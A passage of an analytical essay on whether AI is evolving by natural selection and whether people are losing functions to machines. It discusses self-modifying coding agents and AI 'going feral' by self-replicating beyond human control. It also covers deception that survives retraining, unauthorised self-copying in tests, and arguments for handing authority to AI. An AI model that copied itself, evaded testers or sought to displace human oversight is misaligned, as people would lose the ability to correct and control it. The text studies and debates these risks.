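Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some recent systems are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their leading example comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, who built a population of coding agents that rewrite themselves. A coding agent is software that lets a language model read, write and run code. The system begins with one agent and repeats four steps:

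1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chances rise with its test score and fall with the number of offspring it already has.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent changes its own code accordingly, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent can still edit code, and otherwise discards it.

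After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems the team used from SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Newer coding systems score far higher, but the comparisons within the experiment are still informative. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon slowed, so the agents' improvements to themselves helped them make further improvements. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only the best scorers would have lost that lineage.

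This is a fairly good case of heredity with variation. Each new agent inherits its parent's code, including improvements the parent made after looking at its mistakes. The improvements also helped with a language model the team hadn't used during the run. With that model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

But only the software around the language model evolved, because the team left the model unchanged. The agents also had no influence over the rule for choosing parents or over the tests. They ran in isolated environments with time limits, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that humans still decided which agents did well. That seems right, and it makes the 2025 system a breeder scenario, though with unusually capable agents.

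Other self-modifying systems differ in some of these features. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. This resembles selection among lineages, though people still define what counts as productive.

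### Family trees of open models

Outside the laboratory, the largest record of descent among AI models is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models there and traced which models were made from which. Some lines of descent were nearly 40 generations long. Some models had far more offspring than others. One IBM model had 18 direct offspring. Only two of those had offspring of their own, yet the family grew to 147 models.

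The team used each model's labels, such as its licence, languages and task, as a stand-in for DNA. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, as expected if models inherit traits. But siblings were more like each other than like their parent.

Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed a random 15% of its labels, it would share 85% with its parent but only about 72% with a sibling, because both siblings would have changed. Siblings can resemble each other more than they resemble their parent only if they tend to change in the same direction. For example, a model that handles many languages may have dozens of offspring that all list only English.

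Laufer and colleagues found many such trends. Licences moved from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original licence. The range of languages that models supported narrowed towards English. Models' documentation shrank to about half the length of their parent models' documentation.

Parent and child also had different licence labels in 14.98% of 320,065 cases, and different task labels in 23% of cases. If those rates applied equally to every lineage, about 44% of lineages would keep the same licence for five generations, and about 27% would keep the same task.

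These figures probably understate how much models inherit, because a developer can change a licence label without changing how the model works. The weights would be a better equivalent of DNA, since fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, but the study did not compare them. The family records are also incomplete. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that more than 60% of models on the site lacked information about their origins, and proposed reconstructing family trees from the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) makes the task manageable by assuming that every model has one parent and no generation is missing. Both assumptions can fail, because developers sometimes merge models and don't publish every version.

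Even so, the models clearly form lineages in which descendants inherit changes, but they don't reproduce by themselves. Every branch in the record exists because somebody thought a model was worth adapting, and the trends in licences and languages mostly reflect what developers found convenient or useful.

### AI's share in making its successors

People may not always do most of this work. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from close to zero at the start of the year (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work. Сизов (2026) adds in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, and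 that in August more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at the same time.

That is a very fast rise, but Claude could do a great deal of research without passing on traits to a new model. Claude would pass on traits if the new model started from Claude's weights or learned from its outputs.

The estimate also doesn't measure who decides which models survive. A breeder who delegates nearly all the work on a farm is still a breeder if they choose which animals to mate. If AI systems designed the tests, judged the results and recommended which model to release, people could formally make the final choice with little independent basis for it. AI's share in those decisions would therefore be more useful to know than its share in research as a whole.

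### Hendrycks's argument and the domestication argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will gradually take such decisions away from people. AI agents can easily meet Lewontin's conditions, because later agents can inherit traits by imitating earlier ones. Companies that delegate more to AI outcompete more cautious companies, so human supervision shrinks. Agents with fewer scruples then do better, because an agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more. Careful developers can't prevent this alone, because less careful developers' agents will spread instead.

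Hendrycks expects selection to produce selfish AI, but he defines selfishness broadly, as behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts, even if it has no selfish intent. By this definition, a payroll program that replaces a clerk may be selfish while doing exactly what its owner wants. Selection can therefore favour selfish AI without favouring AI that resists human control.

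*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, predicts that AI will be fitter than humans, but it is also unclear what "fitter" means in this comparison. Software already copies itself faster than people have children, and this alone does not reduce the number of children. Faster copying threatens people only if the copies use up something people need or gain power over them.

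In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this shows what AI will become. Dogs also meet the conditions, and they became tamer because people bred the tame ones. Customers, regulators and companies similarly want AI that is obedient and helpful.

Boudry and Friederich also borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, offspring inherit small, undirected changes from one or two parents. AI developers, by contrast, copy ideas from competitors (horizontal transmission), replace whole designs at once, and can partly predict what a change will do. The more that intelligent planning guides the process, the less reason there is to expect the ruthless traits that evolution often produces in the wild. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI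 could be a grave danger if it went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

The point about horizontal transmission is not very reassuring, since bacteria often exchange genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Domestication is a better argument, but it depends on breeders being able to see the trait they are selecting. A farmer can tell whether a dog bites, but a company that wants an honest AI can only select one that looks honest in tests. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread.

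### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered the domestication argument in their April paper. Boudry responded in a May Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and in a letter to PNAS. Müller and his coauthors defended their position in July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Both sides consider uncontrolled evolution dangerous, but they disagree about how well breeding works and how close AI is to escaping it.

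Much of the dispute concerns whether more capable AI is harder to control. The April paper points out that farmers selected cattle for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters and are as easy to control as ever. He thinks a drive to dominate requires either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is weak, though, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and uses the internet can apply its ability in many more ways.

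The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can adapt it, and the April paper says this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Even if the company selects for docility, later users may select for engagement, for evading filters or for skill at cyberattacks. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced the many kinds of dogs and crops, and that breeders' varied aims make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. He adds that harmful AI bred by criminals would serve the criminals' purposes, much as cigarettes serve those of tobacco companies. His account of who would be to blame is fair, but an AI bred to evade filters would still benefit from that ability if it escaped.

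Boudry thinks current models produce deceptive text mainly because they continue the kind of story a prompt sets up. Companies then retrain the models that do this, so deception lowers their fitness. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or training, especially if the AI can also act. Their argument seems stronger. Retraining may also leave behind the deception that testers don't notice, much as antibiotics can leave behind resistant bacteria.

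The July reply adds that breeding can fail even when humans remain in charge, because testers judge a complex AI by its behaviour and can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses. A company that tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If people then used the model a million times a day, it would fail this way about ten times daily.

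Boudry's letter called the authors' view of how close the danger is "overstated". They answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in tests. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could let uncontrolled evolution begin. For that to happen, the copies would also have to stay running, differ in ways they pass on, and keep finding computers for further copies.

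If AI did go feral, Boudry expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI helping to hunt down feral AI. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He acknowledges that our ancestors drove several species of large animals extinct, but thinks our case is different because we would have tame AI as intelligent allies, which those animals lacked. On this argument, people's safety depends on the tame systems staying both loyal and competitive.

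Boudry also objected to the April paper's comparison with a "Wuhan moment". He argued that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say they meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and that stricter rules could have reduced the risk.

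They also invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that policy should address the worst case when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. But the version they quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, calls for "cost-effective measures", so costs still matter. In practice, the two sides favor fairly similar policies. Boudry thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating agents, and the April paper proposes requiring human approval before an AI system can deploy itself.

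### Five properties to measure

Measuring how close particular systems are to evolving by themselves would make intuitions about timing matter less. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties. The table assesses three of the systems described above on these properties.

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | Models on Hugging Face |
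|---|---|---|---|
| Creates copies autonomously | Yes | Partly: agents write new versions when a fixed program picks them | No, people do |
| Passes on changes | Yes | Yes, in the agent's code | Yes, mainly in the weights |
| Source of variation | Changes to the programs' code | Agents rewriting themselves | People fine-tuning and merging |
| What selects | Competition for memory and processor time | Tests and rules that researchers chose | Developers' choices |
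| Access to the outside world | None | Very limited | Depends on the user |

No system in the table both copies itself autonomously and has wide access to the outside world. Tierra's programs evolved freely but were confined, while models from Hugging Face can run almost anywhere but need people to copy them. A system with both abilities would be much more worrying than a system with only one.

Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges. They also propose firm limits, including no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing and no unsupervised self-deployment. These proposals are sensible, and more precise than asking whether AI is wild or tame, partly because an agent's memory and tools can now change while its model stays the same. In Continual Harness, a system they cite, an agent revises its own prompt,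 skills and memory during a single continuous run.

The proposal still doesn't specify how much of each property is too much. The properties also don't measure harm, since Tierra has most of them and is harmless. All five concern only AI, so a system could have them without people being part of it.

### Whether evolving AI is yet a transition

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see early signs of a major transition. They note that AI systems are growing more complex, that adapters and merges are changing how these systems pass on what they have learned, and that teams of agents are starting to work as larger units. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, who wrote the Open Forum article, does not think such signs are evidence of a transition yet.

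Teams of agents are the most interesting of the three signs because they could be tested against the theory of individuality. To count as an individual, a team would have to produce new teams that inherited its way of working, and selection among teams would have to outweigh selection among their members. A company could provide the scaffold by copying whole teams that did well and never copying agents separately. That might eventually produce a new kind of individual, but one made up of AI agents, not people.

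The April paper names two thresholds that AI has not crossed. People still maintain the systems, and the rules under which companies deploy AI still limit open-ended evolution. So the paper itself describes a transition that may happen in the future.

AI could displace people without completing any such transition. The Brighter Side recounts the paper's example of cyanobacteria, microbes whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. They neither absorbed those organisms nor intended them harm. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that an efficient self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Rainey, who is mainly concerned with incorporation, has also warned that self-replicating AI could spread rapidly beyond human control.

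For now, AI's dependence on human maintenance limits how far this could go. A lineage that destroyed the societies that make its chips and run its power stations would soon die out too. This might still happen, because selection has no foresight, and some parasites kill their hosts. A lineage could also leave people alive but poorer and less free while it still needed them, or replace them altogether if it could run its own factories. In both cases people and AI would reproduce separately, so people would not be parts of a larger individual.

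## Studies of AI in use: are people losing functions to machines?

AI systems still depend on people for chips, power and repairs. If a transition were under way, people should also be coming to depend on AI. They might lose abilities that machines take over, get more of their culture from machines, or let machines influence who has children with whom. The first two are easier to measure, but influence on reproduction matters most for whether people are becoming parts of a larger individual.

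### Doctors who work with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the camera image. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was switched on, so the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it.

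In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This is the best-known evidence that AI makes professionals worse at working alone, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison. The later patients were slightly younger and more often men. The drop remained after the team adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects the patients also differed in other ways. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI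 in clinical reasoning, adds that the season or an existing trend might explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

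| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection rate had changed significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss of skill might fade once they stop using it.

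But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The results are also statistically consistent with a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

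### Learning with and without AI

Experiments on learning give firmer evidence about cause and effect because researchers assign access to AI at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. The students had four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. Some used a chatbot like ChatGPT, some used a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, and some worked without AI.

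The ordinary chatbot raised grades on practice problems by 48%. When the researchers took it away, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The version that gave hints raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later loss.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after about ten minutes. Participants solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group.

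That gap is probably an overestimate. The team had excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the team tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations. The AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, but in the second the difference could easily have been due to chance.

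A smaller experiment found a larger effect in skilled workers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use AI did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic reports that they then averaged 50% on a quiz without AI, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code.

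But AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without it. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

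Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, because students in the AI group more often admitted breaking the test's rules. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduced the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so the experiments that found harm are not typical.

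Differences in time and effort probably explain much of the disagreement. Both groups of undergraduates studied for about the same time, so students with AI could spend less of it writing and more of it reading. Outside an experiment, many people use AI to finish sooner. How people use AI also seems to matter. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group, probably because they were more able or more motivated to begin with.

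Few experiments last long enough to show the effects of years of use. *One Click Away* describes a two-year randomised trial, in 18 Tennessee middle schools, of an AI tutor that coached students instead of giving answers. The tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as practising on the same website without AI.

Students who choose their own tools may do much worse. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for up to 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment fell by 30%. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams had dropped by 20%. After about two years, scores on the entrance exams for high school and college had fallen by 24% and 18%. About 80% of the AI users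 appeared to be outsourcing their homework, and the losses were concentrated among these students.

These figures cover far more students over a longer period than the experiments, but the students were not randomly assigned to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues compared students who adopted it with students who never did, and assumed that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. But a student who starts using AI for homework because they are losing interest in school might have done worse in exams anyway. The comparison group was also unusual, since only about a fifth of students said they had never used AI by the end of the study. The estimated loss after five months of use fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, which suggests that students or teachers were adapting.

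People may not notice that they are learning less. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI improved people's work while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage afterwards. Yet they rated their success in the unaided round higher than people who had never had AI rated theirs.

Even a large loss of skill would not be inherited, since children can still learn what their parents have forgotten. A skill can disappear from a society if nobody is left to teach it, but people could recover it from books or work it out again, whereas a mitochondrion can't regain a gene it has lost. People also came to depend deeply on farming and writing without becoming parts of a new individual.

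### Machine words in human speech

People now seem to be picking up some habits from chatbots, which learned to write from people. Hiromu Yakura, Levin Brinkmann and their colleagues analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks on YouTube and podcast conversations. They found that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, speakers abruptly began to use words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often.

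Some of the people giving talks may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped write. A 2025 study by Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek largely avoids this problem by using unscripted podcasts about science and technology. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while synonyms not associated with AI showed no clear trend. This makes an influence from AI more likely, but the study could not rule out ordinary language change, because some of these words were already spreading and people also pick them up from each other.

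The effect may also depend on continued exposure. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, a detector flagged 22 percentage points more text as AI-generated in essays by students who were allowed to use AI than in other students' essays. When the same students wrote without AI a week later, the difference had almost disappeared. Their AI-assisted essays were no more alike than the other students' essays, although brainstorming experiments have found that AI makes people's ideas more similar.

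People and AI could influence each other in a loop. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models one in which people rely on AI, AI text enters the pool of data, and new models learn from that pool. Depending on the conditions, people and AI improve together, reach a fragile balance, or decline together. In a simulation, greater reliance on AI could tip the system into a state with little diversity. The simulation shows that this loss of diversity is possible under the model's assumptions, but not how likely it is.

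In *Cognition spaces*, Ricard Solé and colleagues, including Hochberg, connect this kind of feedback to evolutionary transitions. They describe people and AI as already adapting to each other in a roughly Lamarckian way, as people change how they think and their changed behaviour shapes later AI through training. If AI systems gained real agency and evolved by themselves, this could become Darwinian coevolution and lead to a major transition.

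The paper's main analogy is with transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in a genome. They multiplied in complex cells, and some eventually took on useful functions there. Solé and colleagues compare this with how ideas can now multiply in language models as well as in human minds.

They also outline a mathematical model of how an idea spreads through a mixed population of people and language models. An idea becomes more common if it spreads better than average, and it can mutate into similar ideas. People and language models also differ in how long they retain an idea:

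dE/dt = α(Nx − E)

Here E is how much exposure to an idea has built up, N is how much material people and machines produce, and x is the idea's share of that material. α is the rate at which old exposure fades, which is higher for people than for language models. Suppose it is 1 per year for people and 0.1 for the models. Three years after everyone stops using a phrase, people would retain 5% of their exposure to it and the models 74%. The models could then reintroduce phrases that people had dropped.

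Solé and colleagues present no results from this model. The model also gives little support to their suggestion that human-AI pairs could become a unit of selection. It tracks only how common ideas are in a shared pool, with no separate pairs and no births, so it could show that ideas evolve but not that the pairs had become individuals. Solé and colleagues also acknowledge that a stable larger individual would need some way to align its members' interests and suppress conflict, and that people might instead become dependent or less autonomous.

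### Matching and embryo selection

Machine influence on reproduction is already common if helping couples meet counts. Michael Rosenfeld, Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen reported in 2019 that about 39% of heterosexual American couples who got together in 2017 had met online, up from 22% in 2009. The 39% includes people who met through social media or games, where an algorithm may have played little part. In a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, one in ten Americans with a partner, and one in five of those under 30, had met that partner through a dating site or app.

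Surveys like these can show how couples met, but not what the algorithm contributed. The algorithm may mainly determine whom people see. In 2017, Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel used machine learning to try to predict attraction between speed daters from more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences. Their models could partly predict who would be popular and who would like many others, but not which two people would particularly like each other.

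Many children alive today would not exist if a dating app had shown their parents different profiles, but this isn't necessarily natural selection. Changing who pairs up changes which genes are combined in a child, but it changes how common those genes are only if it also affects how many children people have. Village matchmakers influenced marriages much more directly without becoming part of the resulting families.

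Embryo selection gives a machine a more direct role. In IVF, a clinic often has several embryos and must decide which to transfer first. Peter Illingworth and colleagues tested an AI system for this in a randomised trial with 1,066 patients at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% when the AI chose and 48.2% when embryologists chose using a standard method.

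The difference could easily be chance, but the results were too uncertain to show that the AI was at least nearly as good, as the trial was meant to do. The AI took about a tenth of the time. An earlier trial by Aisling Ahlström and colleagues, published in 2022, tested a simpler scoring algorithm and also found almost no difference in pregnancy rates. Clinics might therefore adopt such systems to save work, even if the systems don't lead to more births.

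An AI that chooses between embryos selects among a couple's possible children. If it consistently favoured some inherited trait, it could make that trait more common, much as a breeder does. But IVF accounts for less than 3% of American births, and these systems look for embryos likely to lead to a pregnancy. The child also doesn't inherit the AI, because the clinic keeps it, updates it and uses it for other families.

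### Institutions that need people less

AI could reduce people's importance without affecting births. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can use this need to win better treatment, for example by striking. Voting and other formal rights also protect them, but Kulveit and colleagues think those rights work better when institutions depend on people's cooperation.

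If AI does the same work more cheaply, companies that keep human workers lose business to those that don't. People then earn less, and their preferences have less effect on what the economy produces. Governments can raise more of their revenue from AI companies and run more of the state with machines, so they lose less if citizens are unhappy. Culture might normally help people resist, but AI would also be producing more of it. All of this could happen without anyone intending it or any AI seeking power, because the people making decisions at each stage may be responding sensibly to competition.

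In Lo and Zhao's model, helping people brings less benefit once AI can restore itself. Even so, when AI can grow without people, feedback between the two populations can reinforce human growth as well as decline.

Countries that live on oil money offer a partial test of the argument about governments, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work. Many of these countries have been undemocratic, which fits the argument. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has kept them. Many governments also support pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, although these people have relatives who work, and pensioners vote in large numbers. Governments that need people less have one less reason to treat them well, but other reasons may be enough.

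The argument closely resembles the biological finding that parts become dispensable when something else can do their work. If institutions kept supporting people they no longer needed, those people would be vestigial to those institutions in roughly the biological sense. But they would still have children of their own, so they would not have become parts of a new individual.

The share of national income that goes to workers seems relevant to this question. In the US national accounts, employees' pay and benefits fell from about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 to just over half in the early 2020s.

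Most of that fall came before chatbots existed, so it must have other causes, perhaps weaker unions, higher profits at dominant companies or a shift towards industries that employ few people. If the share falls further, it will be hard to separate AI's effect from theirs. Total pay can also rise while the share falls. If total income grew by 10% while the share fell from 51% to 50%, total pay would rise by about 8%.

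More importantly, the share measures what workers receive, not how much would stop if they left. A few technicians at a power station may earn a tiny part of a country's income while the whole economy depends on them. More informative measures would be how long companies and public services could run during a strike, and how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages.

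## Ethical arguments: would becoming a part be a loss?

Measures like these could show whether a society still needs its people, but not whether it would be bad for people to become parts of something larger. Hochberg is fairly relaxed about that, because earlier losses of autonomy led to what he calls, in a release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, "more complex and stable forms of organisation".

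### From complexity to value

Hochberg doesn't say that the result would be better. An argument that people should welcome the change would also have to assume that more complex and stable things are better, and biology can't show that. The malaria parasite has a complex life cycle in two hosts, and making it more complex would not improve the world. A dictatorship can be stable for generations. Natural selection favours wholes that leave more successors, whether or not anyone in them has a good life.

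A weaker, more plausible premise is that complexity is necessary for much of what people value, since only complex things, such as animals with brains, seem able to enjoy anything. The value would then lie in the experiences, so a more complex whole would be better only if it or its parts had better experiences.

Earlier transitions are also weak moral precedents, because most of the parts had no welfare to lose. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost its independence and most of its genes, but presumably felt nothing before or after. People have plans, friendships and pains, so a similar change could harm them. Humans who approve of the origin of the complex cell are also among the wholes it produced, whereas they would be parts of a human–AI individual, as mitochondria are parts of a cell.

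Insect colonies might be an exception. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, list bees among the animals whose flexible, learned behaviour would suggest consciousness if a person showed it, but find it hard to say whether such animals feel anything. If bees do, beings with welfare became parts when hives evolved. Nobody knows whether a worker's life is better or worse than a solitary bee's.

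### Autonomy, well-being and existence

People could lose their autonomy, their well-being or their existence as persons, and losing one doesn't mean losing the others. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors". A well-kept Labrador has a pleasant life but little autonomy. People in a poor but free country may have more autonomy and lower well-being. A population whose members all live freely and well could still die out through low birth rates.

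"Autonomy" means different things in biology and ethics. A cell has lost autonomy in the biological sense when it can no longer survive or reproduce apart from the body. In ethics, people have autonomy if they can run their own lives for their own reasons. Farming and medicine made people less able to survive alone, but probably gave many of them more choice about how to live. Someone who could not have children without an inherited AI device would have lost biological autonomy, but might still vote, change jobs and ignore the device's advice. Their ethical autonomy would be threatened if somebody could exploit that dependence.

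Rainey uses the word "horrific" for a human society built like a beehive, not for a union with AI, and only "from the stance of currently extant humans". People raised in such a society might instead be content. But their contentment would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing, since the process that took away their choices would also have shaped what they wanted.

The same doubt applies to people today, whose wish to have children is partly a product of natural selection. So horror at the hive doesn't settle the matter by itself. The hive would still be wrong because most people in it could not have children or leave, and the society would treat them purely as a means to other people's reproduction.

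The transition could also be worse for people than its end result. Compulsory AI devices, and selection strict enough to leave many families without descendants, would harm people who did not live to see the transition completed.

### Self-government under a benevolent AI

Suppose an AI coordinated human affairs so well that everyone was healthy, safe and comfortable. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even optimistic visions of this kind leave little room for self-determination. Teslo spoke to someone at a large AI company who expected a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule humanity permanently. That person didn't prefer this outcome, but saw no alternative and thought it much better than everyone dying.

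In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a similar case, in which a good despot managed all of a people's affairs. He thought the despot's subjects would become passive, since people have little reason to think hard about decisions they can't affect.

Other arguments for self-government hold even if people's abilities don't decline. People who can't overrule a system can't correct it if it makes mistakes or its aims change. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because they are still at the master's mercy.

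Delegating decisions is compatible with self-government as long as people can take those decisions back. A defender of AI coordination could argue that free people routinely delegate to judges, central banks and airline pilots, and they are often better off for it. But a legislature can change a central bank's powers, and passengers can take the train instead. Biological incorporation fits this condition poorly because the parts can no longer leave once the transition is complete. It would also bind descendants who had no say in it.

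### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. Mills reported in Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compared this with letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

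Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical" cases. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what the systems think it makes sense to reward in people. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

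Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said the article had blurred the difference between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He often favours the latter, but would slow or stop it in some cases, such as when AI builds its own successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

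Rival leaders presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*, which supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

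Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already attacked the "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard in October. This is his term for a shared intuition in the industry that AI will inevitably take control of companies and governments, whether or not that is good. According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he mainly argued that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has. He conceded that he could be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. The published version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adds that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

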